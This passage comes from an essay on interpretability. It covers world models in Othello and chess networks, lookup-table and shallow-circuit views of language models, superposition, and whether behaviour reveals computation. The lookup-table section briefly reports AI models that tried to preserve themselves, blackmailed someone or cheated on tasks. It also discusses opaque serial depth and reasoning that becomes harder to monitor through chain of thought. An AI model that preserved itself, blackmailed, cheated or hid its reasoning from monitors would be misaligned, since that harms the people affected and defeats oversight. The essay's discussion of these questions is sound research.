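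Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, added evidence that this representation of the board causally affects the moves the network predicts. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. The features were very similar across models.

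In 2024, another group reported that Othello-GPT uses many heuristics. This is compatible with the earlier probe results, which show that the network has information about the board. The heuristics may be how it gets that information, since local rules that each deal with a few squares could together produce an accurate board. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics would be enough to predict legal moves reliably, whereas in arithmetic no heuristic is likely to work for every result.

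How reliably the network represents the board depends on its training. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues compared a version of the network trained on artificially generated games with one trained on championship games. When they made each version continue from moves it would not have chosen, the first still nearly always produced legal games, but the second failed immediately. Championship players rarely make pointless moves, so the second version may have needed to learn only patterns that hold in sensible games.

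The same researchers gave language models logic puzzles about seating arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough information to determine the arrangement. But no model scored above 0.60 on a measure of how well it distinguished different states of the puzzle, while a system with a correct world model would score 1. A model can therefore solve every problem in a set without coherently representing the situation the problems describe.

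### Looking ahead in chess

Conventional chess programs search by trying out possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, then judging the resulting positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer that plays strongly without being programmed to search. A conventional program had already used search to evaluate the positions in the training data, and the network learned to predict those evaluations. Chess games soon reach positions that nobody has played before, so a table of known positions can't explain the network's strength. It might judge positions by their general features, or it might have learned to look ahead within a forward pass.

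Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence of look-ahead in the network that proposes moves in the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), they used tactical puzzles with a single best line of play, in which the right first move is hard to see without considering what follows. Patching the network's internal values at the squares where pieces would move later in that line had unusually large effects on its choice of first move. They also got supporting results from probes and from switching off attention heads.

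This is good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves, but Jenner and colleagues do not know the exact algorithm. They examined only one line of play at a time, whereas search in the usual sense involves comparing several. They also chose puzzles in which looking ahead was especially likely, so heuristics could still account for most of Leela's ordinary moves.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms at different distances, and that it considers more than one possible line. How far it looks ahead varied greatly between positions. Considering several lines brings the network closer to search, although it may still compare them quite crudely.

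*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tests whether Leela gets some chess puzzles wrong because other parts of the network override its look-ahead, even though the look-ahead works normally. Leela still gives some probability to the correct move in these puzzles. If that probability comes from look-ahead, disrupting the look-ahead mechanism should reduce it. The paper concludes that learned priors, which are general preferences for some kinds of move over others, do override look-ahead. A bad move is therefore weak evidence that the network has no procedure for finding a good one.

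### Adding a table on purpose

In all these cases, researchers had to discover what training had produced. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, instead built a lookup table into a language model and measured how much it helped. Their module, called Engram, comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. It works as follows:

1. At each position in the text, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, after merging variants such as capital and small letters.
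2. Hash functions turn these short sequences into addresses in a large table.
3. The module fetches the list of numbers stored at each address. Training has adjusted these numbers like any other weights.
4. It compares what it has fetched with the network's current information about the wider context, and scales it down if the two don't fit. This helps when a phrase has several meanings or when two phrases share an address.
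5. It adds the result to the network's internal values, and the ordinary layers carry on from there.

Every entry in the table is literally stored under a short piece of text. The entries are not answers, though, because the network still has to compute how to use each one.

The researchers started from a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative blocks of neurons, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. They kept the total number of weights and the computation per token fixed, and varied how they divided the spare weights between the experts and the table. With no table, a model of about 10 billion weights had a loss of 1.7248. The loss was lowest, at 1.7109, when the table got about 20% of the spare weights. For a smaller model, the best share was 20–25%. When the table got about 60%, the advantage disappeared, and with a larger share the model did worse than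 with no table.

This is a direct measurement of the trade-off between storage and computation, at least for this design. The improvement in loss is small, less than 1%, but it was worth more on some tests. Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion weights on the same text, one of which had 5.7 billion of its weights in a table:

| Test | Without table (%) | With table (%) |
|---|---|---|
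| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (individual facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The table improved reasoning the most, although one would expect it to help most with facts. The researchers argue that ordinary models waste layers reconstructing what a table could supply at once. They cite an earlier study of how a model processes the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first three layers, the values at the last word represent only the country. They represent a royal title by layer 4 and Diana herself only at layer 6. If a lookup replaces these steps, more layers are left for everything else, and the number of layers limits what a single forward pass can compute. Consistent with this,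 layer 5 of the model with a table most resembled roughly layer 12 of the model without one. This evidence is indirect, because two layers can hold similar information without serving the same function.

Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in the finished model. The model kept only 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage. These figures may exaggerate how much the model depends on the table, because it was never trained without the table. But the difference between the two kinds of test is large, and both were run on the same set of weights. So storage, heuristics and algorithms can coexist in one network, and how much each contributes depends on the task.

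## Language models as lookup tables of small circuits

The March 2026 LessWrong post *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* suggests that a language model is an enormous lookup table whose entries are small circuits instead of answers. On this view, each input selects a few of the circuits. One circuit can serve many different prompts, so the size argument against Block's table doesn't apply to this one.

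The post's author started from a surprise. Had somebody told them in 2019 how capable the AI systems of early 2026 would be, they would have expected almost uncontrollable optimisers that tirelessly pursued their goals and exploited every loophole. The actual models seemed capable without being like that. The author's explanation has four premises:

- A forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence.
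- A network still has room for a very large number of component circuits, because they can overlap on the same neurons.
- The output of one circuit is in a form that others can use, so circuits can work in chains.
- A shallow computation, based on easily recognised features of the input, selects which circuits to use.

### How deep GPT-3 is

The post estimates the depth of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 with 96 layers and a width of 12,288. A layer mostly multiplies lists of numbers by matrices. Each number in the result is a sum of 12,288 products. A circuit can compute all the products at once and then add them in pairs, like the tree of XOR gates for parity. Since log₂ 12,288 is about 13.6, the sum takes 14 rounds of addition.

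The post counts five such multiplications per layer, each taking 13 or 14 steps, and one softmax, the operation in attention that turns scores into proportions. GPT-3 can read 2,048 tokens, so adding up the scores takes another 11 steps. Counting 14 steps for each multiplication gives 5 × 14 + 11 = 81 steps per layer, or 7,776 for all 96 layers.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives the formula layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17) for standard transformers. For GPT-3 this is 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064, within about 4% of the other estimate. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated 4,490 steps for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest, at their maximum text lengths. Doubling the text length adds only 20 steps for the largest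 model.

These are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues restrict the search to circuits that aren't vastly bigger than the network. Without this restriction, a giant lookup table would count, and its depth would depend only on the length of the input, not on the length of the original computation.

Eight thousand steps is shallow compared with a conventional chess program, which can perform billions of operations in sequence while it considers a move. Each step is a single operation on one or two numbers, and most of the steps add up long lists of numbers. The premise of limited depth is therefore well supported for ordinary transformers. Among open models that write a chain of thought, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000.

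### How circuits can overlap

The premise about storage depends on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer of width 12,288 has room for only 12,288 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√12,288, or 0.009, where 1 means identical. If ten features are active and the network checks for an eleventh, the overlaps add up to an error of only about 0.03. With several thousand active features, the error would be too large to ignore. Superposition therefore works best when each input activates few features.

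Computing with overlapping features is harder than storing them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, considered a network that has to compute the AND of every pair of features. The obvious design has one neuron per pair, which comes to 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Their design needs far fewer when there are many features:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it responds when at least two of them are on.
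2. To find a AND b, take the average of all the neurons connected to both a and b.
3. If a and b are both on, all of these neurons respond. If only a is on, a neuron responds only when its subset happens to include some other active feature. This is rare, so the average stays close to zero.

The remaining errors would grow from layer to layer, so the researchers follow each computing layer with one that reduces the errors. They prove that a network of width d can then imitate a circuit about d^1.5 gates wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 12,288, the circuit would be about 1.4 million gates wide, though the ignored factors could change this number considerably.

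The proof covers fully connected networks whose features are either on or off, and rarely on. Real features may be different, and Hänni and colleagues warn that their way of looking at networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused". They also prove that wide enough networks with random weights already represent all the pairwise ANDs, so a probe might find a feature that the network never uses.

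It isn't clear how much computation in superposition trained networks do. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence of error correction in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model whose outputs hardly changed when researchers slightly altered its internal values. According to the titles of two posts in *Comp-In-Sup*, LessWrong's index on the subject, "compressed computation" is probably not computation in superposition (June 2025), but likely is when training uses a different measure of error (July 2026).

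A commenter on the March 2026 post said its author was "wildly overestimating" how much computation fits into superposition, because the circuits have to fit into the weights as well as the neurons. A small circuit of width d needs about d² weights per layer, and a large network of width D has about D². According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the maximum number of circuits is about D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where z is the number of circuits active in one forward pass. If GPT-3 used ten circuits of width 10 at a time, the maximum would be about 15,000 circuits. If it used only one at a time, the maximum would be about 1.5 million. *Block structured computation in superposition* describes a network slightly wider than D that runs D²/d² circuits, one at a time, without error.

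The author had guessed, while calling the guess extremely speculative, that a model with a trillion weights contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits. That limit would allow almost a thousand circuits per weight, which is possible only if the circuits share most of their parts. The author also worried that there might be too few circuits. The number that fit grows only as a power of the network's width, whereas the number of situations an agent might meet grows exponentially with the length of its interaction with the world. If a model can't hold a circuit for each kind of situation, it has to combine circuits in new ways.

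### Opportunistic behaviour and alignment

If the selection of circuits is shallow, a model with a hard problem should try one familiar strategy after another. The author thinks language models often do this, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to form a more complicated strategy. The author gives a similar account of models that tried to preserve themselves, blackmailed somebody or cheated on a task. They seemed to take whatever option was available, without hiding it carefully afterwards or making it part of a larger plan. This account describes models up to March 2026, and the incidents of the following summer are a harder test of it. Even if the account is accurate, a system that has a goal but plans badly might behave the same way.

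The author is optimistic about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend. If a model is a large but finite collection of shallow circuits, ordinary training on human feedback could strengthen the good ones and weaken or delete the bad ones, and enough training could check almost all of them. Developers might still not spend enough on this training, but the model wouldn't be working against them.

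One commenter asked what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers or recalls a fact to be aligned. The author also had doubts, writing that each circuit was aligned "insofar such a shallow program can be misaligned at all". But even if every circuit is aligned, the model as a whole may not be. A model might have one circuit that recognises embarrassing information, another that identifies who would want to keep it secret, and a third that writes persuasive letters. Each has legitimate uses, but together they are enough for blackmail. Developers would therefore have to check combinations of circuits, and 15,000 circuits already form more than 100 million pairs. Another commenter expected this kind of alignment to hold only in situations similar to those in training.

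### What happens between tokens

The author admits that chain of thought is a difficulty for the theory and may make the question moot, since a model that writes for long enough can connect a great many circuits. The author still suspects that general search would be awkward to carry out this way, and compares the process to a row of copies of the same person. Each copy listens to the previous one, thinks for perhaps a second, repeats what they heard and adds a single word. A word carries only about ten bits, and the author thinks people keep much more than this in mind while they reason.

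Several commenters objected that attention also passes on the model's earlier internal values. This is a good objection to the analogy, but the limit on depth remains because each step the model doesn't write out still uses up layers.

The limit also depends on the model's design. Redwood Research points out that if a model feeds its internal values back into its first layer instead of writing tokens, the depths of successive passes add up. A thousand such passes through a network as deep as GPT-3 would allow about eight million sequential steps with no readable text in between. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its model Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than that of earlier models. Redwood Research considers greater depth a possible reason but says the cause is unclear.

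A more basic objection is that shallow pieces can make up almost any program. One commenter compared each circuit to a logic gate, and another thought that a large enough collection of circuits could be very agentic. This agrees with the theorem that a transformer can solve any problem in P if it can write enough tokens. A reply to *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, a post with a similar argument about width and depth, says that chain of thought is probably enough if the model is sufficiently trained to use it. The shallowness of each pass therefore gives us little reason to expect the whole system to lack agency.

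Other commenters pointed out that people also rely on shallow heuristics and have a small short-term memory. The author replied that human agency seems to involve some general-purpose search, but wasn't sure. Either way, the comparison shows that a system can have agency even if its parts rely on shallow heuristics.

One comment suggested that training might favour small circuits because it adjusts the weights to improve predictions on particular examples, which leads to many local improvements, whereas evolution selects mutations by their effects over a lifetime and so rewards a general learning ability that is useful again and again. The explanation is plausible, but local adjustments don't always produce local solutions. Nanda's network first memorised sums but ended up with a general algorithm.

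### The bag of heuristics

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a post from October 2024, proposed a similar picture. It defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that a network learned from its training data, such as a lookup or an if-then rule. The post claims that it is useful to think of a network's computation as a combination of heuristics, and offers a guess that researchers might be able to break down a single forward pass into between a thousand and a million of them. It also claims, with less confidence, that learning more heuristics and ways to combine them is enough to reach and surpass artificial general intelligence.

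The two posts describe neural networks in similar ways but draw different conclusions. The March 2026 post uses shallow circuits to explain why models aren't relentless optimisers. The earlier post accepts that a network may search and plan, and claims only that heuristics carry out the search. It warns that any kind of high-level behaviour could emerge from heuristics.

The hypothesis's main weakness is that some versions are unfalsifiable. As its author admits, we can break down basically any computation into heuristics if we can use as many as we like. The author answered that the heuristics should at least add up to something people can understand. A commenter replied that this doesn't follow, because people can easily understand a logic gate without understanding a computer made of logic gates. The author thought we would rarely need to understand so many parts at once and could use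 automated tools, but agreed that the claim doesn't strictly follow.

The commenter suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable. For example, a heuristic might depend on fewer than five others in the layers below, pass on at most 30 bits, and have fewer than five different uses. The numbers are arbitrary, but some limits of this kind are necessary. The author agreed that limits would make the hypothesis stronger but preferred to do more experiments before choosing any.

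### Evidence for and against

Models seem to use only a small part of their components for many tasks. For example, the arithmetic circuits in Llama 3 needed about 1.5% of the neurons in each later layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that individual neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features that researchers extract with a separately trained network. This supports the idea that a model uses few components on each input. It also suggests that, at least in the cases studied, the computation may be less spread out over the neurons than superposition led people to expect.

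Some evidence also supports shallow selection. A comment under *Rotations in Superposition* cites work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing and control whether it looks up facts about them. According to the comment, a single first-layer neuron detects this in GPT-2 small, while the lookup it controls is presumably very complex. This one example doesn't establish that reasoning strategies are selected in the same way.

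*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) approximated a model's predictions with rules based on the frequencies of short token sequences. On a collection of simple children's stories, the best set of rules matched the model's top prediction up to 79% of the time. The paper calls this a description rather than an explanation, because the method picks a suitable rule after seeing each prediction and can't determine in advance which rule will fit. A lookup-table account of a language model must also explain how the model selects its circuits, since without that selection the stored circuits would not make a working model.

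The evidence may also make the circuits look more separate than they are. Mondorf, Wold and Plank note in *Circuit Compositions* that most researchers look for the circuit behind one task without asking how it relates to the circuits for similar tasks. Simple heuristics are also easier to find than complicated mechanisms, as the October 2024 post acknowledges. Some sharing is already known. Llama 3.1, for example, uses the same machinery for addition and for working out months. Sharing alone doesn't count against the view, because circuits that can work in chains should be reusable.

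Finding a single general procedure for search would count much more strongly against the lookup-table view. Researchers could find the parts of a model that compare possible chess moves and disable them. If the model also lost the ability to plan a journey or find an error in a program, but could still recall facts and write fluently, those parts would probably do something more general than recognise familiar chess patterns. The evidence would be even stronger if the model also needed those parts to play a newly invented game. The look-ahead in Leela doesn't settle the question, because Leela only plays chess.

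Behaviour can provide a weaker test. According to *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, long tasks are hard for models because they are more likely to contain a rare subtask. If the problem is depth instead, models should fail when they have to perform many dependent steps without writing them down, even if every step is common. Testers could vary the rarity of the subtasks and the number of dependent steps separately. But a model that succeeds might have found a shortcut, like the constant-depth circuit for parity, so testers would still have to look inside it to learn how it got the answer.

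## When identical behaviour hides different computation

The expressions 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) give the same number for every x, but they describe different steps. If x is 3, the first method doubles it to get 6 and then adds 2, while the second adds 1 to get 4 and then doubles that, so both give 8. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, uses this pair to criticise the idea that a network's inputs and outputs settle which algorithm it implements. Even if you tested every possible x, you couldn't tell which method a system was using without finding out whether its intermediate result for 3 is 6 or 4.

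Sometimes, though, outputs reveal a good deal about what is inside a system. How much they reveal depends on what we already know about the system and how detailed a description we want.

### Black boxes with a limited number of states

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied machines that an experimenter can operate but not open. Such a machine has a finite number of internal states. Its output depends on its current state, and its next state depends on its current state and the button the experimenter presses. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify the machine if the number of states is unknown. For any experiment, some other machine would give the same outputs during the experiment but behave differently later.

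Suppose a machine has one button and a lamp. You read the lamp, then press the button and read the lamp again three times. The readings are off, on, off, on. A machine that alternates between two states fits these readings. So does a machine that cycles through five states with the lamp off, on, off, on, on. A fifth reading would distinguish these two, but however many readings you take, some machine with a longer cycle will fit them all.

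Now suppose you know that the machine has at most three states and can always get back to each of them. Because it has only one button, it must go through its states in a fixed cycle. If the cycle had one state, the lamp would never change. If it had three, the fourth reading would match the first, but the first was off and the fourth was on. The cycle must therefore have two states, and four readings were enough to identify the machine.

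Moore's general result assumes that a machine can always return to a state it has left. If it couldn't, for example because a fuse had blown, a single experiment might never reveal what it would otherwise have done. Moore also assumed that no two states behave alike in all circumstances. A four-state machine whose lamp goes off, on, off, on would be indistinguishable from the two-state machine.

Even a successful experiment identifies only a machine's states and the transitions between them. A machine that keeps a running parity needs two states, but engineers could build it from many different arrangements of gates. Moore's result thus lets us infer behaviour on all inputs from a limited number of tests, but not how the machine works out its next state, just as we couldn't tell from outputs alone whether a machine computes 2x + 2 or 2(x + 1).

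The experiment can also take impractically long. For example, a lock with two buttons might open only after a particular sequence of 20 presses. The lock needs only about 21 states, but there are about a million possible codes, and every wrong code gives the same response. A language model's state would include the text so far, so the number of states is finite but far too large for its finiteness to help in practice.

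### Recovering a network's weights from its function

We can learn much more if we know that the system is a neural network and can see its exact numerical outputs. For example, suppose a network has one neuron and computes 3·ReLU(2x − 4). Its graph is flat up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. We could find the bend and the slope from the graph, but we couldn't recover the 3 and the 2 separately, because 6·ReLU(x − 2) has the same graph. If the network had several neurons, we also couldn't recover their order, because it doesn't affect their sum. Rescaling a neuron's weights in this way, or reordering the neurons, changes the network's weights but not its function. Mathematicians call such changes symmetries.

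For many networks, symmetries are the only reason different weights can compute the same function. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved this for networks with one layer of neurons that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU. If no neuron is redundant, the network's outputs on all inputs determine its weights, except for the order of the neurons and certain changes of sign. Charles Fefferman extended the result in 1994 to tanh networks with many layers, apart from exceptional choices of weights. Later work established similar results for many ReLU networks, in which rescaling takes the place of changing signs.

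Morrison's pair is an example of rescaling, since 2·ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(2x + 2) are the same function. The theorems therefore don't determine his choice between them, even in ideal conditions. But the two neurons differ only by a factor of two, which is like measuring the same length in different units.

These theorems don't help someone who has only a few answers from a large language model. They assume that we know the function exactly at every point, but a chatbot's user usually sees sampled tokens and not the probabilities behind them. Tokens are also discrete, so the user can't vary the input gradually to find where the function bends. A few answers also contain far too little information to determine the weights. A trillion 16-bit weights take up 16 trillion bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits. Recovering an arbitrary set of weights would therefore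 take about a trillion tokens, even if every token carried that maximum.

Large networks may also contain redundant neurons, which the theorems exclude. Most of the neurons in Merrill and colleagues' parity network were redundant, so its predictions revealed little about their weights. Someone who recovered all the weights would still have to work out what they compute.

### The Clock and the Pizza

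In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two algorithms in small transformers that had learned to add modulo 59. They called one the Clock and the other the Pizza. The Clock was the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had already discovered.

The Pizza also represents numbers as points on a dial, but it takes the midpoint of the two numbers being added. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and every pair that does so has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. The network can therefore compute the sum by finding which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint.

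The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. With 59 marks, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some midpoints are still very close to the centre.

On each dial, the Pizza's score for a possible answer c is the Clock's score, cos(w(a + b − c)), multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so the correct answer's score falls from 1 towards 0 as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the dial. The Pizza network used three main dials, with frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the formula gives the correct answer a score of 0.03 on the dial with frequency 17, but 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two. Using several dials can therefore compensate for a low score on one of them.

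Both networks gave the right answer to every sum, so a tester who recorded only their answers would have found no difference. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them in three ways:

- **Scores.** In the Pizza network, the correct answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers. In the Clock network it depended on this much less.
- **Small changes.** The researchers compared how a score responded to a small change in the representation of either number. The two responses had a similarity of 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.
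- **Removing dials.** When they kept only one dial, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain differences. With three dials it got 91.4% right, while the Clock network got 100%.

The scores are also outputs, so the networks behaved identically only in their final answers. This does not conflict with the theorems about recovering weights, which require exact numerical outputs.

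The networks' design affected which method they learned. The Clock requires multiplying values, which attention can do, while the Pizza requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. When the researchers gradually weakened the attention mechanism, the learned method changed fairly sharply from Clock to Pizza. These two methods don't cover every network, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles. The paper leaves the others mostly unexplained.

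McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The networks do a less exact version of this. Neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's dial, and combining the groups from several dials singles out the answer. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers.

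The two papers are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. McCracken and colleagues explain why so many networks use several frequencies, but to predict which sums will fail when somebody removes a dial, we need to know whether the network uses a Clock or a Pizza.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every pixel. The researchers could also draw each neuron's values as a picture and see how the skull develops through the layers.

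One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary program varied the networks that drew those pictures to produce the next generation. A second network had the same architecture but started with new random weights and was trained in the conventional way to copy the skull. The two pictures look identical.

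The evolved network builds the skull from symmetrical patterns that appear in early layers. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetrical only in the last layer, and the pictures its neurons produce before that look disorderly. When the researchers varied one weight at a time, some weights in the evolved network made the mouth open or one eye wink while the rest of the skull stayed intact. Changing a weight in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

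The researchers chose which changes to show, though they tried to pick representative ones and published the rest. The trained network might also contain tidy features that are spread over many neurons. The researchers tested this by examining combinations of neurons and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and they still found the same contrast. Networks with only ReLU neurons also learned disorderly representations.

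This is good evidence that nearly identical outputs can come from very different computations, but it doesn't show how common such disorder is in large models. The paper suggests that the order of learning matters. In the evolved network's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before the skull, so later pictures could reuse it. The conventionally trained network was fitted to the finished picture from the start. In an earlier experiment, networks evolved towards a fixed target picture were larger than the Picbreeder originals, so the fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and conventional training.

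### Several explanations of one network

In both comparisons, the researchers learned more by looking inside the networks. But even complete access to a network may not give a unique explanation of it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible component circuit.

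There are many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. You can check that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check whether only the first bit is 1 or only the second is. The researchers looked for such algorithms in two ways:

1. They listed the parts of the network that could compute XOR alone, and then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 component circuits with perfect accuracy. On average, each had about 536 interpretations that were consistent from layer to layer.
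2. They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and made the corresponding change in the network. They found 159 different ways to match the algorithms to the network perfectly, and both algorithms had perfect matches.

The ambiguity comes from translating numbers into logic. For example, the neuron ReLU(a + b) outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "true", but AND if we count only 2 as "true". In the two-neuron XOR network described earlier, the other neuron already computes AND, so reading both as AND would leave too little information to explain the output. In a larger network, more combinations of readings can explain the output. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of each layer from two neurons to five,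 the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates, and it didn't remove the problem. The researchers also found 3,209 component circuits that worked in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

There are several possible replies:

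- **We may not need a unique explanation.** An explanation is useful if it lets us predict and control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is reasonable for many purposes, but two explanations that agree about one set of interventions might disagree about another.
- **We could prefer the simplest explanation.** Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one additional neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.
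- **We could use stricter tests.** Researchers could require an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those of the parts it leaves out, or to pass several independent tests.
- **Large models might be different.** The experiments used tiny networks and simple tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to explain why.

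The total of more than 45,000 explanations probably overstates the disagreement, because the researchers count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and some of the circuits may differ only in parts that hardly matter. But two different algorithms also matched the network perfectly, which is a more serious ambiguity.

### Testing claimed circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied strict tests to component circuits that other researchers had described. An ideal component circuit should meet three conditions:

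- **It matches the model.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better.
- **The rest can't do the task.** If we remove the circuit, how well the remaining network does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- **It has no unnecessary connections.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a path that the researchers had added at random.

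Two of the circuits came from transformers that researchers had built from known programs. The other four came from trained models. One continued repeated text, another named the next variable in a description of a Python function, a third chose the right person in sentences such as "John gave an apple to", and the fourth completed a range of years with a later year.

| Circuit | Matches the model | Rest can't do the task | No unnecessary connections |
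|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from programs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Python variables | No | No | Yes |
| Right person | No | No | No |
| Later year | No | No | No |

The circuits could still be real despite these failures. The ones for choosing a person and for choosing a year, both in GPT-2 small, reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the person circuit's connections, and about half of the year circuit's, with little effect on how well each matched the model.

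The test for matching the model is also so strict that a circuit would fail it by doing very slightly worse on every prompt, even if the difference had no practical importance. Passing the first two tests means only that the researchers found no significant difference or dependence, and they did not measure how often the tests would miss one. The results are best taken as evidence that these circuits include important parts of the mechanism, though the boundaries are uncertain.

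### When the difference matters

If two systems agree on every possible input, they will also agree after a distribution shift, however differently they compute. But we usually know only that they agree on the tested inputs, and knowing how they compute can help predict what they will do on the rest. For example, knowing which attention layers the small sorting models relied on would have helped predict which of them would fail on longer lists.

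*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* gives an older example. GPT-3 correctly said that 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers make 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. The paper concludes that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for different objects, although a model with one adding mechanism could also have misread a number. GPT-4 got both right, but it might have learned a single general method or kept separate methods that both worked. More correct answers to similar problems couldn't settle which, and the difference might appear only on unusual problems.

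Interventions can reveal a difference even between systems that give the same output for every input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same point about representations. Developers intervene when they remove parts of a network to make it smaller, round its weights, or edit it to change some behaviour. The Clock and Pizza networks responded differently to losing a dial, and the two skull networks responded differently to a change in one weight. A developer who wanted to widen the skull's mouth could do so easily in only one of the skull networks.

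The effects of further training depend on a model's existing computation, because training changes the weights that implement it. Teaching a model a better arithmetic method in calculus could also improve its physics if it uses the same mechanism for arithmetic in both subjects, but might not if it uses separate ones.

Morrison proposes using this effect to define which algorithm a network implements. Changing 2x + 2 into 4x + 2 takes one adjustment, but changing it into 4x + 4 takes two. Changing 2(x + 1) into 4x + 4 takes only one, because 4x + 4 is 4(x + 1), but changing it into 4x + 2, which is 4(x + ½), takes two. A network that uses 2x + 2 should therefore learn 4x + 2 faster, and one that uses 2(x + 1) should learn 4x + 4 faster. Morrison trained two small networks on the same data, with different initial weights, until both had a low error. One then learned functions like 4x + 4 faster,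 and the other learned functions like 4x + 2 faster.

Comparing two networks only illustrates the idea, and they might have learned at different speeds for reasons unrelated to these formulas. Morrison's definition also has the odd consequence that the algorithm a network implements depends on the rule used to train it further, though he thinks this is less objectionable than it first appears. Even someone who rejects the definition can use the test to predict what a network will learn easily, which may not be clear from its current answers.

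## From input and output types to claims about agency

Even a network's complete behaviour can leave open how it computes, so its input-output type must reveal less still. Yet a common argument about language models starts from the type:

1. A language model takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token.
2. A system that only does this does not choose actions in order to bring about an outcome.
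3. Therefore, a language model is not an agent.

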